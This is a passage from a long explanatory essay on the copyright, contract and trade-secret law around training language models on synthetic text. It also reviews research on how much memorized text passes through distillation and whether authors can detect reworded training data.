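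Allen's argument is somewhat persuasive. Someone who rejects hundreds of images until one matches what they had in mind has influenced the final picture more than someone who accepts the first result. But even if he wins, the ruling may not help developers of synthetic data much. Allen used hundreds of prompts to make one picture, while a developer might use one prompt template, and a script that changes the topic each time, to make 10,000 texts that no employee reads.

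Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-authorship rule will have little practical effect. That may be right for artists and writers, who usually contribute something of their own. But a corpus that a script generates is much closer to Thaler's picture, for which he listed a machine as the sole author.

### How people bring protection back

The Copyright Office recognizes copyright in human-written material that remains visible in AI output, in creative changes to the output, and in creative selection or arrangement of several outputs. If a biology teacher writes a paragraph about chlorophyll and the model expands it into a chapter, the teacher's paragraph stays protected wherever it appears in the chapter, but no one owns the copyright in the rest.

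The Copyright Office registered an image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* for Kent Keirsey's selection and arrangement of its parts. Keirsey generated a picture and then used AI tools to replace chosen parts of it, one after another, while his company recorded the process on video (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?*, 2025).

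The law professor Edward Lee, who runs that site, welcomes the registration but doubts that the Office can sensibly separate this kind of editing from repeated prompting. Keirsey, after all, also typed prompts, though only for smaller areas of the picture. The Office answers that he controlled where each element went. Lee later filed a brief supporting Allen, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

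The developer of a synthetic corpus might claim copyright in the choice of what to include. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that the Office generally expects such a claim to involve more than two or three elements. A corpus of ten million texts easily exceeds that number, but the choice must also be creative. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory that listed every subscriber in alphabetical order, regardless of how much work had gone into it.

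Most of the selection in a synthetic corpus is closer to that in the Feist telephone directory than to that in the AI-generated image "A Single Piece of American Cheese". If software discards every text that resembles a source book too closely or scores below 7 out of 10 for quality, nobody has chosen the individual texts, only the rule for filtering them. Arrangement is unlikely to support a copyright claim either, because developers usually shuffle training text into a random order.

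If a teacher reads 10,000 synthetic explanations, picks the 200 best and arranges them as a biology course, the developer would have a good claim to copyright in that selection and order. A rival that copied the whole course could infringe that copyright. But a rival training a model wants the separate texts, and it probably would not infringe by taking 30 of the explanations and mixing them with others, because each explanation remains unowned.

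Editing gives stronger protection because it adds human sentences to the texts, but it also brings back the paperwork the developer hoped to avoid. An employer normally owns what its employees write at work. Freelancers often own their contributions unless they sign them over, so a developer that pays freelancers to correct a million texts needs a signed agreement with each freelancer. If it registers the edited corpus, it must also disclaim the machine-written parts when they make up more than a trivial share.

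### Britain and China

The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects "computer-generated" works, which no human wrote, for 50 years. The author is deemed to be the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". A British developer that bought the books, trained the first model and ran the prompts would have a strong claim to be that person.

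When one company builds the model and another prompts it, it is less clear who owns the output. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about an arcade pool game, the judge treated the game's designer as the author of the images on the screen and found that the player, whose moves determined which images appeared, had contributed no artistic skill. By analogy, the company that made a model might have a better claim to the output than its customer, though a customer who writes detailed prompts does more creative work than the player did.

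The British rule is also hard to apply because UK courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and a text with no human author can hardly meet that test. The UK government began consulting in December 2024 on whether to abolish the rule. Both problems make the rule a risky basis for a developer's business.

Chinese courts have found human authorship where the US Copyright Office would probably find none. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright protection to a picture of a young woman that a man had made with Stable Diffusion. The court reasoned that his choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing early results, reflected his personal judgment. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70, from a blogger who had used the picture without permission. In 2019, a Shenzhen court protected a stock-market report written by Tencent's Dreamwriter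 software, crediting the Tencent staff who chose the data, templates and conditions for publication.

The Shenzhen case is the more useful precedent for a text corpus, because Tencent's staff had designed a system that wrote articles automatically. Later decisions have been stricter. In 2025, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to an AI image because the user could not produce records of how he had made it. A developer that wants to claim ownership in China should therefore keep its prompts, settings and drafts.

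These differences matter when a corpus crosses borders. A US developer that finds a Chinese company's synthetic dataset online cannot assume that the text is unowned everywhere just because no person wrote it. Copying it might be lawful in San Francisco but infringing in Shenzhen.

### Protecting a corpus without copyright

The developer can reuse unowned text in later models and other products, such as a biology app, without asking anyone or paying again, as long as the text copies no source work. A rival that obtains the text can use it just as freely. Publishing the corpus under a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use would do little to stop the rival, because the license's conditions depend on a copyright that the publisher can enforce.

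Even a valid copyright might not stop the rival, which could argue that training on the corpus is fair use, as the developer argued about the lighthouse novel. The developer would then have to rely on *ROSS* and argue that the rival was copying to build a direct competitor. That would be awkward for the developer if an author were making the same argument against it.

Trade secrecy is better protection for a corpus that stays in-house. US law protects information that has commercial value because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The developer would limit which staff can download the corpus, log their access and have contractors sign confidentiality agreements. If an engineer took the files to a competitor, the developer could sue both, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

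Trade secret protection ends when the material is published, and it doesn't stop rivals from making the same thing independently or working it out from a product they lawfully obtained. For example, a competitor that buys the same books and asks its own model for 10,000 explanations of photosynthesis does not violate the developer's trade secret rights.

A rival might instead put millions of questions to the second model and train on the answers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a hacker had used software to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be trade-secret theft even though each quote was public. A developer could try the same argument, but it would have to show that the answers revealed a secret, such as its corpus, and that the questioning went beyond ordinary use of its product.

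A developer that shares a corpus can protect it by contract, for example by having a partner promise to train only one model on the text and never pass it on. The promise doesn't bind a stranger who receives a leaked copy, so the developer needs secrecy as well.

The European Union has a separate database right, which lasts 15 years and stops others from taking a substantial part of a database. It requires a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents but no human author, so it seems well suited to a company that has spent millions checking synthetic text.

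The EU's Court of Justice made the database right much narrower in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). The Board spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses and races, and William Hill, a bookmaker, used some of the data on its website. The court ruled that money spent finding and checking existing material counts towards the right, but money spent creating material or checking it during creation does not. This excludes the work of a developer that generates explanations and immediately filters them. The developer might have a claim over later work, such as combining several finished datasets and verifying the result. Only people and companies with sufficient ties to the EU can hold the right, so most American developers could not claim it directly.

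Secrecy is therefore the main protection for most developers, with contracts for anyone they let in.

### What providers allow

All this assumes the developer generates text with its own model. Paying for access to someone else's would be much easier, and the customer would usually get whatever rights there are in the output. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign to the user all of its "right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output", though there may be no rights to assign.

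The same terms restrict what the user may do with the output. The examples below are from versions published or in force in 2024 and 2025. Providers often revise their terms, so a developer should save a dated copy of the terms in force when it generated each batch.

| Model or service | Rule on training with outputs | Effect on the route |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Rules out a general-purpose second model |
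| Anthropic, commercial terms | Customers may not use it "to train competing AI models" | The same |
| Google, Gemini API | Users may not "develop models that compete with the Services" | The same |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Users may not use outputs "to improve any other large language model" | Allows only Llama 3 and models based on it |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Allowed, but the name of a released model must start with "Llama" | Allows the route, with conditions |
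| DeepSeek-R1 | Expressly allows "distillation for training other LLMs" | Allows the route |

The table shows that the license of a downloadable model does not always allow distillation. Meta released the weights of both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but changed its rule on outputs between the two in July 2024. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, a short, permissive software license.

The word "compete" leaves some room for argument. A program that sorts email into folders hardly competes with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's business terms have contained an exception for certain classifiers that the customer doesn't sell. A biology tutor is a harder case, because students also use ChatGPT to study biology. A general assistant trained mostly on another assistant's output is plainly what these clauses are meant to prevent.

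### Are those terms enforceable?

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of the restrictions in AI providers' terms of use would fail in court. People break these restrictions constantly, and Henderson and Lemley found that providers had done little in response beyond suspending some accounts.

Their argument starts from what a license is, which is normally permission to do something that the owner of a right could otherwise forbid. If nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs, and probably nobody holds it in the weights either, it is unclear what the provider is licensing. A person who ignores the terms has not infringed anything, so the provider can only claim that the person broke a promise.

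Terms of service bind only those who agreed to them. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for 500 physics problems and posts them on a public website, and a developer that never agreed to OpenAI's terms trains on them. OpenAI could perhaps sue the student, but it would have trouble finding a claim against the developer.

Federal law may block a claim under the contract, even against a customer. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract claims are based on state law. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a website could not sue Google for breaching terms that prohibited copying the song lyrics it displayed, which the website had transcribed but did not own. In 2024, Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, relied on federal copyright law to reject claims by the social network X against a company that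 had copied public posts by X's users.

Like the lyrics website, a model provider is trying to control copies of text it does not own. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on competition have an even weaker legal basis than bans on harmful uses. They also think bans on competition are bad policy, because such bans "create quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist", discourage good-faith research and limit competition. They concede that striking the terms down would leave providers with fewer ways to stop misuse, and would rather have legislators decide which uses to prohibit. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) highlights their charge of "a certain hypocrisy" against companies that call their own training on public data fair use while forbidding others to do the same.

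The best reply comes from *ProCD*, the telephone-directory case, in which another appeals court enforced a license over listings that it assumed had no copyright. The court reasoned that a contract differs from a copyright because it binds only the people who agreed to it. Appeals courts disagree on this point, so the result may depend on where the provider sues. Courts are also likely to give more weight to a negotiated contract between two companies than to terms that a user clicked past.

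Section 301 overrides claims about works "within the subject matter of copyright". If AI output is not a work of authorship at all, a provider could argue that it falls outside that subject matter, so the provider's contract survives. *ProCD* points the other way on subject matter, because the court there treated unprotected listings as within copyright's general subject matter. No court appears to have settled the question for AI output.

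Proving a loss would also be difficult, because a developer that spent $50,000 on outputs has already paid the provider's normal price. The provider would have to show how many customers it lost because the second model existed, and how much worse that model would have been without the forbidden text.

Other scholars take the contracts more seriously. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from individual outputs than from what systems learn through training and feedback, and examines how contracts divide up that learning where copyright does not. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider voiding problematic terms by law and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Such penalties make sense only if unenforceable terms still influence people. They probably do, since a startup will not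 want to tell investors who ask about its training data that it broke a contract it thought was invalid.

### The distillation disputes

Recent disputes suggest that providers rely more on controlling access than on suing. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and accused it of breaking the rule against building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry.

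In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy human customer could also reach the average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, so the provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic announced better detection and tighter access controls, but no lawsuit.

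These disputes produced no ruling on whether the terms are valid, but they show that a provider can seriously harm a developer without one. A developer that loses its account halfway through generating a corpus has to finish with a different model, whose text may differ in quality and style. The allegation of fake accounts is a separate issue from the competition clauses, because a court that refused to enforce a ban on distillation might still penalize a company that lied about its identity to get access.

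### Using its own first model

A developer that trains its first model from scratch avoids these terms. It doesn't have to decide whether a biology tutor competes with ChatGPT, and no provider can close its account. It may still have obligations to publishers under any licenses for the source works.

Training from scratch is meant to avoid other providers' terms. If the developer instead starts with Llama 3 and continues training it on purchased books, Meta's license, including its rule on outputs, still governs the result. The developer would also break a provider's terms, less visibly, if an engineer used ChatGPT to write a few thousand sample answers for the first model's post-training.

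Once the second model is on sale, a rival can subscribe, collect its answers and train a third model on them. The developer can ban distillation in its own terms, but it would face the same doubts as OpenAI and Anthropic about whether it could enforce the ban.

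## Is a second model free of the first model's copyright problems?

Under current US law, a second model is mostly free of the first model's copyright problems, as long as no protected expression passes from one to the other. Copyright liability comes from copying expression, and training on non-infringing text copies none of the lighthouse novel. But the company that built both models is still responsible for the first training. Two researchers also want courts to presume that a second model inherits the first model's infringement.

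### How the first training affects the second model

Suppose the developer bought the lighthouse novel and a court finds the first training fair. The novelist then has no claim over that training, and none over the second model merely because it learned from the first. To sue over the second model, the novelist would need to find protected expression that the developer copied, such as a near copy in the corpus or in the second model's output. A near copy in the corpus could infringe when the first model writes it and again when the developer duplicates it for the second training. The developer would argue that the second training is as transformative as the first, but no court appears to have decided that.

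Suppose the developer bought the novel but loses on fair use. The novelist can claim damages for the training of the first model and ask the court to stop further infringement. Section 503 of the Copyright Act also lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and "articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced. The first model might fit either description if it has memorized the novel. A second model that can't reproduce the novel fits neither, so a developer that had already generated its corpus might lose the first model and keep the second.

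The novelist could also try to claim some of the second model's earnings, because the Act entitles an owner to the infringer's profits "attributable to the infringement". In *Polar Bear v. Timex* (2004), a federal appeals court required owners to prove a causal link between the infringement and such indirect profits. Even with that link, the share could be small. If the second model earned a $100 million profit and the court divided all of it equally among 100,000 books, each author would receive $1,000. An author who had registered the book in time might do better with statutory damages.

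If the developer pirated the novel, the author has a further claim over the download, which a later purchase doesn't erase. Piracy does not automatically make the training unlawful, since Meta won on training in *Kadrey* despite using pirate libraries. Dow Jones Risk Journal's *Synthetic Data in AI Model Training* (2026) warns that developers may have to decommission models trained on unlawfully obtained data, even if their outputs appear lawful, but it cites no copyright ruling that required this. In a 2021 consumer protection case, however, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

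| First training | Claim over the first model | Claim over a second model that copies no protected expression | What would improve the developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought books, fair use | None for the training | None | A license would avoid having to litigate fair use |
| Bought books, not fair use | Damages, an injunction, perhaps destruction | Perhaps a share of profits | A license covering training and synthetic data |
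| Pirated books | Damages for the download, and for the training if it was not fair use | Perhaps a share of profits if the training infringed | Buying or licensing before copying anything |

Buying the books removes the piracy claim but leaves the fair use question open. A suitable license settles both, although its terms may restrict the second model in ways that copyright does not.

A separate company that buys the finished corpus never copied the novel for the first training, so it generally isn't liable for that training unless it directed or assisted it. But if the corpus contains a passage that nearly copies the novel, the buyer can infringe by copying that passage, even unknowingly. Its good faith would mainly reduce the damages. In the *ROSS* case, a supplier's memos carried protected headnotes into another company's training data.

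### Is synthetic text a derivative work?

An author might argue that everything the first model produces is a derivative work, because the model could not have produced it without the works it was trained on. The Copyright Act's definition seems to support this argument, since it covers any work "based upon one or more preexisting works". In ordinary English, a synthetic crime story is arguably based on the crime novels used to train the model.

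Courts read the definition more narrowly. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright claimed that the film *E.T.* derived from her musical about stranded aliens. The appeals court held that a work must be substantially similar to the earlier one to be an infringing derivative. An author therefore has to identify protected expression that was copied in the synthetic text. For the same reason, the *Tremblay* court rejected the claim that every output of a model infringes every book the model was trained on.

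The argument is much stronger when the developer gives the model a particular text to reword. Changing all the words is not a defense. A French translation of the lighthouse novel would share few words with the original, but translations are the Act's first example of a derivative work.

A test developed for software suggests where courts might draw the line. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an appeals court described the earlier program at several levels of generality, filtered out the parts copyright does not protect, and compared the rest with the program alleged to infringe. Courts have since applied similar filtering to other works.

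Suppose the biology textbook explains photosynthesis through a long analogy with a bakery, in which sunlight is the oven and sugar is the bread. A court would filter out the chemistry and any standard order of explanation. If the model's rewording keeps the bakery and develops it in the same way, some protected expression may remain even though no sentence matches. If the developer asks only for an explanation of photosynthesis and the model invents its own analogy, the output may contain none of the textbook's protected expression.

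The law professor Peter Lee (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI*, makes a similar distinction with pictures. Rotating the plane in a copyrighted photograph by ninety degrees produces a new image, but that image may still infringe, and so may a model trained on it. Lee sees synthetic data as a promising way to reduce copyright risk, but argues that it may move infringement earlier in the supply chain instead of removing it. The outcome depends on how close the synthetic data is to the real data. He adds that someone may own creative parts of a synthetic dataset, in which case the developer may need their permission too.

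A law-firm post on LexBlog about EU law distinguishes a model that learns general patterns from one that strips, augments or scrambles existing material. The second kind has a closer link to its sources and a greater risk of infringement.

According to Lee, US courts would probably disagree about whether a machine working with little human input can infringe the derivative-work right at all. Even a ruling that it can't would give a developer little protection, because the reproduction right also covers substantially similar copies.

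### The proposal to presume taint

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang think that comparing texts is no longer enough. Their January 2026 article, *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, borrows a rule from US criminal procedure called the "fruit of the poisonous tree". If police search a house illegally and find a key to a locker full of stolen goods, the prosecution generally can't use the key or the goods as evidence. In their proposal, a first model whose training infringed copyright is the poisonous tree, and the second model is its fruit.

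The rule would apply only after a court had decided that the first model's training infringed copyright and that no defense, including fair use, excused it. Other authors could then rely on that judgment against the same developer without proving the infringement again.

An author would next have to show that the second model was "principally derived" from the first. Evidence could include that the second model was built from the first model's weights, was distilled from it, or was trained on data that included a material share of its output. Mukherjee and Chang set no percentage, but a second model trained almost entirely on the first model's output would meet almost any threshold.

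The court would then presume that the second model was tainted, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Mukherjee and Chang justify this by pointing out that the developer holds the records. Patent law has a comparable rule for products made by a patented process, because an outsider often can't inspect the factory. The developer could rebut the presumption in two ways:

- **An independent history.** The developer shows that the second model came from other, lawful sources. It would produce dataset lists with digital fingerprints, licenses, and a record of which earlier versions the model grew out of.
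- **A cure.** The developer retrains the model on lawful data, or uses "unlearning" methods that remove the first model's influence, and independent tests confirm the result.

Under the proposal, if the first model's training was unlawful, a developer could remove every near copy from that model's output and still lose a copyright case. This would hurt the synthetic-data route more than anything else in the proposal, because removing near copies is the route's main safeguard.

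If the developer failed to rebut the presumption, the court would choose a remedy proportionate to the harm. It might disable only the affected part of the model, order royalties, or keep the model off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken. It would order the model destroyed only in exceptional cases.

A developer that bought its books would face the presumption if it lost on fair use, but not if it won. Buying the books therefore gives no protection by itself, though a license that covered the training would protect the developer. The article treats training that relies on a permanent library of pirated books as poisonous, but Judge Alsup ruled on Anthropic's library and its training separately, and found the training fair. It is unclear whether such a ruling would satisfy the proposal's first requirement.

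The proposal addresses a real problem, because an author outside the company may be unable to discover what its first model trained on, and each further generation makes the connection harder to see. Requiring a prior judgment keeps the rule from punishing developers on suspicion. But it also leaves a large gap, because a developer that settles before judgment, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*, might never trigger the rule.

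Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that copyright law has no such rule now, and the precedents they offer are weaker than they look. They compare a tainted model to DVDs pressed from a bootleg master, which are unlawful however many steps separate them from the original theft. But each DVD contains the film, while a second model may contain none of the novelist's expression, so Mukherjee and Chang are assuming the point in dispute.

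### Lemley's objection

*The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (Lemley, 2017) examines what should happen when someone infringes while making a product that does not itself infringe. In one example, a musician copies a song onto a laptop to make a new song that samples it. The laptop copy might infringe even if the new song takes too little to do so. According to Lemley, copyright law does not give the owner an injunction or damages against a non-infringing final product.

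He worries about extending liability because almost any wrong has endless consequences. A car crash can make its victim miss work, so the employer loses a contract, the share price falls, and a worried retired shareholder has a heart attack. The driver in a sense caused all of this, but is not legally liable for all of it. A model trained on 100,000 books raises a similar problem. The lighthouse novel contributed something to the first model, and through it to the second, but the public could lose far more from blocking the whole second model than the novelist lost.

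Lemley would allow such liability in some cases, depending on the infringer's state of mind, how likely an owner is to detect the infringement, and how much the final product contributes of its own. The first factor would favor a developer that bought its books and reasonably expected to win on fair use, and the last would favor the developer of a useful general-purpose model. The difficulty of detection favors the author, especially against a developer that pirated books and used a second model to hide the piracy.

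Mukherjee and Chang reply that these factors don't work for chains of models. They argue that automated pipelines spread decisions too widely for a court to find a single intention, and that nobody can measure what one book contributed to a later model. Their argument about measurement is persuasive, but the one about intention is less so, because people at the company decide where to get the books and why to train a second model, and they write emails about those decisions. The ruling in *Bartz* relied partly on such evidence. A court could use Lemley's factors to reserve severe remedies for deliberate laundering, without presuming that every model descended from an infringing one is tainted.

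Trade secret law already reaches further than copyright, because it can make a company liable for a product that contains no secret if the company used a stolen secret to develop it. In *Smith v. Dravo* (1953), a company learned a competitor's confidential designs while negotiating to buy the competitor's business. The court held the company liable partly because it used those designs to design around the competitor's planned patents. A developer that licenses unpublished manuscripts or internal manuals under a confidentiality agreement should therefore be more careful than one that buys novels. If the developer uses that material in ways the agreement doesn't allow, the owner may have a claim over the second model even if the model never repeats a sentence.

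### Is this a clean room?

The proposal for a "dirty" and a "clean" model draws an analogy with the early personal computer industry. The IBM PC had a built-in program called the BIOS, which started the machine and let software use hardware such as the keyboard. To run the same software, a rival's computer needed a BIOS that behaved the same way. IBM had printed its BIOS code in a technical manual but owned the copyright in it.

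Companies such as Compaq and Phoenix Technologies solved this with a "clean room". One group of engineers studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did, including how a program requests the next keystroke and in what form the BIOS returns it. A second group, which had not read IBM's code, wrote a new program from the specification. Records of everything that passed between the groups helped to show that the second had copied nothing. IBM sued Corona and Eagle, two computer makers it accused of copying the code, and both agreed to stop.

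The two-model route resembles a clean room in some ways. The second model trains without the source works, and the developer can record everything that passes between the models, which may include facts but not protected sentences. Courts have also accepted copying as a step toward a non-infringing product, even without a clean room. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's BIOS while building software that let people play its games on a computer. The finished product contained none of Sony's code, and the appeals court found the intermediate copying to be fair use.

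But an engineer's specification is very different from a synthetic corpus. The specification describes functions, which copyright doesn't protect, and the first group writes it to leave out IBM's expression. The first model writes finished prose, which can include a memorized page of the lighthouse novel. If it does, it is no defense that the second model never trained on the novel directly, because copying from a copy still copies the original. The developer has to filter out protected expression, as the people who wrote and reviewed the specification did at Phoenix.

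The first group's work also raised a smaller legal problem than the first model's training does. Engineers could read IBM's manual without making another copy, while training requires many copies of every book. *Connectix* only partly answers this problem, because the court excused copying that was necessary to reach unprotected functions hidden in the code. Any reader can see a novel's language, and a developer could teach a model English from older books whose copyright has expired.

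The second group of engineers also already knew how to program, whereas a second model trained from random weights learns nearly everything from the first. If the developer instead starts with somebody else's finished model, that model may already have been trained on the lighthouse novel, like an engineer who had read IBM's manual at a previous job.

Mukherjee and Chang define a clean room as a model with a wholly separate, lawful history. They argue that a second model does not meet this definition if it learned from an infringing first model.

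A clean room may still help the developer in court. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), NEC commissioned a second version of its disputed chip instructions, written in a clean room without access to Intel's. That version also resembled Intel's, which helped to show that the similarities came from the constraints of the hardware. A developer could similarly generate explanations of photosynthesis with a model that never trained on the textbook. If those explanations contain the disputed phrases, the subject matter is a more likely cause than copying.

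### How much memorized text reaches the second model?

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They distilled a teacher model into a smaller student and checked which of the teacher's training texts each could recite. They used a million web passages and counted a passage as memorized if a model passed the standard 50-token test. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size on the original text in the ordinary way.

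| Model family | Distilled student | Same-size model trained the ordinary way | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

The students memorized less than half as much as the comparison models, and far less than their teachers. In this experiment, however, the students still trained on the original passages. They learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of predicting the token in the text. When the smaller student couldn't match the teacher's confidence about a passage, its predictions could remain uncertain, whereas ordinary training pushed the comparison model to give the original tokens a high probability.

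A second experiment was closer to the synthetic-data route. The researchers gave the Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the next 206, and trained a student on the result. That student also memorized 0.07% of the original passages. But it inherited 50 passages that the teacher had memorized and the comparison model had not, while the student in the first experiment inherited 18. A student may therefore be somewhat more likely to inherit such passages when it is trained on the teacher's text than when it is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

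Because the teacher always output its most likely next token, the memorization test used the same procedure that produced the corpus. So about 3,300 of the million synthetic texts contained an exact 50-token copy generated by the teacher. The student could later reproduce about 700 passages. A developer could have found those 3,300 copies before training the student. In the probability-matching setup, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that the student had memorized and repeated the distillation. The new student memorized only four passages, none of which were among those removed.

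These rates don't measure how much of a famous novel would survive. Most of the memorized passages were easy to compress, which usually means they were repetitive, while the passages most likely to matter in a lawsuit are distinctive and widely quoted. Every synthetic text in the second experiment began with 50 tokens of an original. A developer that supplies only topics should pass on less of the originals, though this experiment did not test that.

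*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) reports a less reassuring result for translation models. Teacher models trained on between 12 million and 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages. They then retranslated the source sentences, and student models trained on the new translations. The students reproduced the original human translations 3.4% more often than comparison models trained directly on those translations.

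The gap was larger for a stricter kind of memorization, in which a model produces the full translation from at most three quarters of the source sentence. Among the translations that each model reproduced, the students had a 57% higher share that met this test. Yet the teachers' output, on which the students were trained, contained only 18.4% of the original translations. In one example, the Polish input stops before the word for "football", but the student still produces "Trinidad and Tobago national football team".

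The students still memorized less than their teachers, so distillation lost some memorized text in both studies. But the studies had opposite results on whether a distilled model memorizes more or less than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. Translation may make memorization unusually likely, because the student receives every original source sentence and there are often few good ways to translate it. Dankers and Raunak reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by briefly training the teacher on high-quality examples before it generated the students' data.

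Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, split 11,000 instructions and answers in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled them into students using the other, so the students never saw the teachers' data. The students still reproduced 11.35% of the examples that their teachers had memorized. This may be less damaging to a clean-room argument than it sounds, because the students were most successful at reproducing examples from classification tasks and questions whose answers were in the supplied text. Those answers are often short and predictable, so a match may not involve any protected expression.

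The legal outcome depends on which passages survive. Under the functional approach that Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take, a second model would be a copy of the lighthouse novel only if someone could extract the novel from it without much difficulty. A student that has lost 80% of its teacher's memorized passages could still count as a copy of one famous book, so the developer has to test the second model on the books most likely to cause trouble as well as on a random sample.

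### Can an author detect reworded training data?

An author who can't extract the novel from a model may still be able to show that it was in the training data. A "membership test" checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unused one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

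These tests can sometimes detect a teacher's training data through a distilled student. Zhang and colleagues ran them on students that had never trained on the teacher's examples, and the best AUC for each distillation method ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 12 pairs of teachers and students and found that the tests had similar overall accuracy on both. According to *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), this can happen because a training example changes the teacher's answers to related questions, and the student learns those answers.

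Whether a test detects private data in a student model can depend on the test used. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers, guided by a teacher with access to private records. Checking how well the student predicted a fixed reference answer often missed the records. Comparing the student's fresh answers with those of similar models trained without the records revealed them. An author checking for their own work would rarely have such comparison models.

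Rewording defeats the standard tests much more thoroughly. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, researchers trained one Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles and another on versions GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. Five tests using the original articles scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the first model, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on the second. When set to wrongly flag no more than 5% of unused articles, the tests detected at least 85% of the articles used for the first model and at most 10% of those used for the second.

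The researchers imitate the rewording. They use another language model to rewrite the opening sentences of the owner's texts in 23 styles, such as lyrics or instructions, and measure how confidently the suspect model continues each one. They test the most promising styles on full texts and pick the best, then refine the rewriting instructions based on how the suspect model continues the rewritten openings. Finally, they rewrite the owner's texts and unused texts in the same way and run an ordinary membership test on both. This consistently strengthened the tests across three families of models.

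The method gives authors a plausible way to investigate a developer that rewords their books page by page. It would probably help much less against a developer that prompts with topics, because a synthetic explanation of photosynthesis would then not be based on a particular textbook page. The near-perfect scores on the original articles also come from further training a finished model on a small dataset, which usually leaves a stronger trace than one pass through a huge corpus.

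A reliable detection could support a claim that the developer had access to the book, and could help persuade a court to order the developer to hand over its training records, but it would not prove that the second model infringes. The author would still need to find protected expression in the corpus, the model or its output. Under Mukherjee and Chang's rule, by contrast, evidence that the second model derives from the first could be enough once a court had found the first training unlawful.

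## How is a mostly synthetic corpus built, and how good are the models trained on it?

Developers now generate synthetic text by the trillion tokens. In several controlled tests, small models trained mostly on such text beat models of the same size trained on web text, especially at math and at answering questions. They do poorly on subjects their sources didn't cover, and they usually improve when the developer mixes in some human writing. The weakness of this route is that the generators behind the large synthetic corpora below were all trained at least partly on scraped web text, not on a library of purchased or licensed works.

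### Choosing seeds

A model given the same prompt a million times tends to write the same few pages, so developers add different material, called a seed, to each prompt. The choice of seed affects how accurate the text is and how closely it follows someone else's work.

| Seed | Where the facts come from | Main factual risk | Closeness to a source work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic, such as "photosynthesis in desert plants" | The model's weights | The model invents details | Low, unless it has memorized a passage |
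| A list of facts about photosynthesis | The list | The model links the facts wrongly | Low for facts about the world, higher for facts that a novelist made up |
| A page of the biology textbook | The page | The model distorts the page | High, because rewording can keep the page's examples and structure |

The legally safest seeds may produce weaker training text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained identical models on different corpora and gave each a combined score from 12 tests. Cosmopedia, which a model wrote from scratch instead of rewording documents, scored 10.3, while four corpora of reworded web pages scored 12.3 to 15.2. An older model generated Cosmopedia, which may explain part of the gap.

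As a compromise, a developer could have the model list the facts on a textbook page, then write a new explanation from the list without seeing the page. The list would serve the same purpose as the specification in a clean room, and someone could check it for copied phrases. This method suits the biology textbook much better than the lighthouse novel, whose "facts" are the novelist's inventions.

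### Writing the text

Most developers ask for many genres. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a synthetic Portuguese corpus that includes tutorials, legal summaries, philosophy articles, children's stories and made-up email exchanges.

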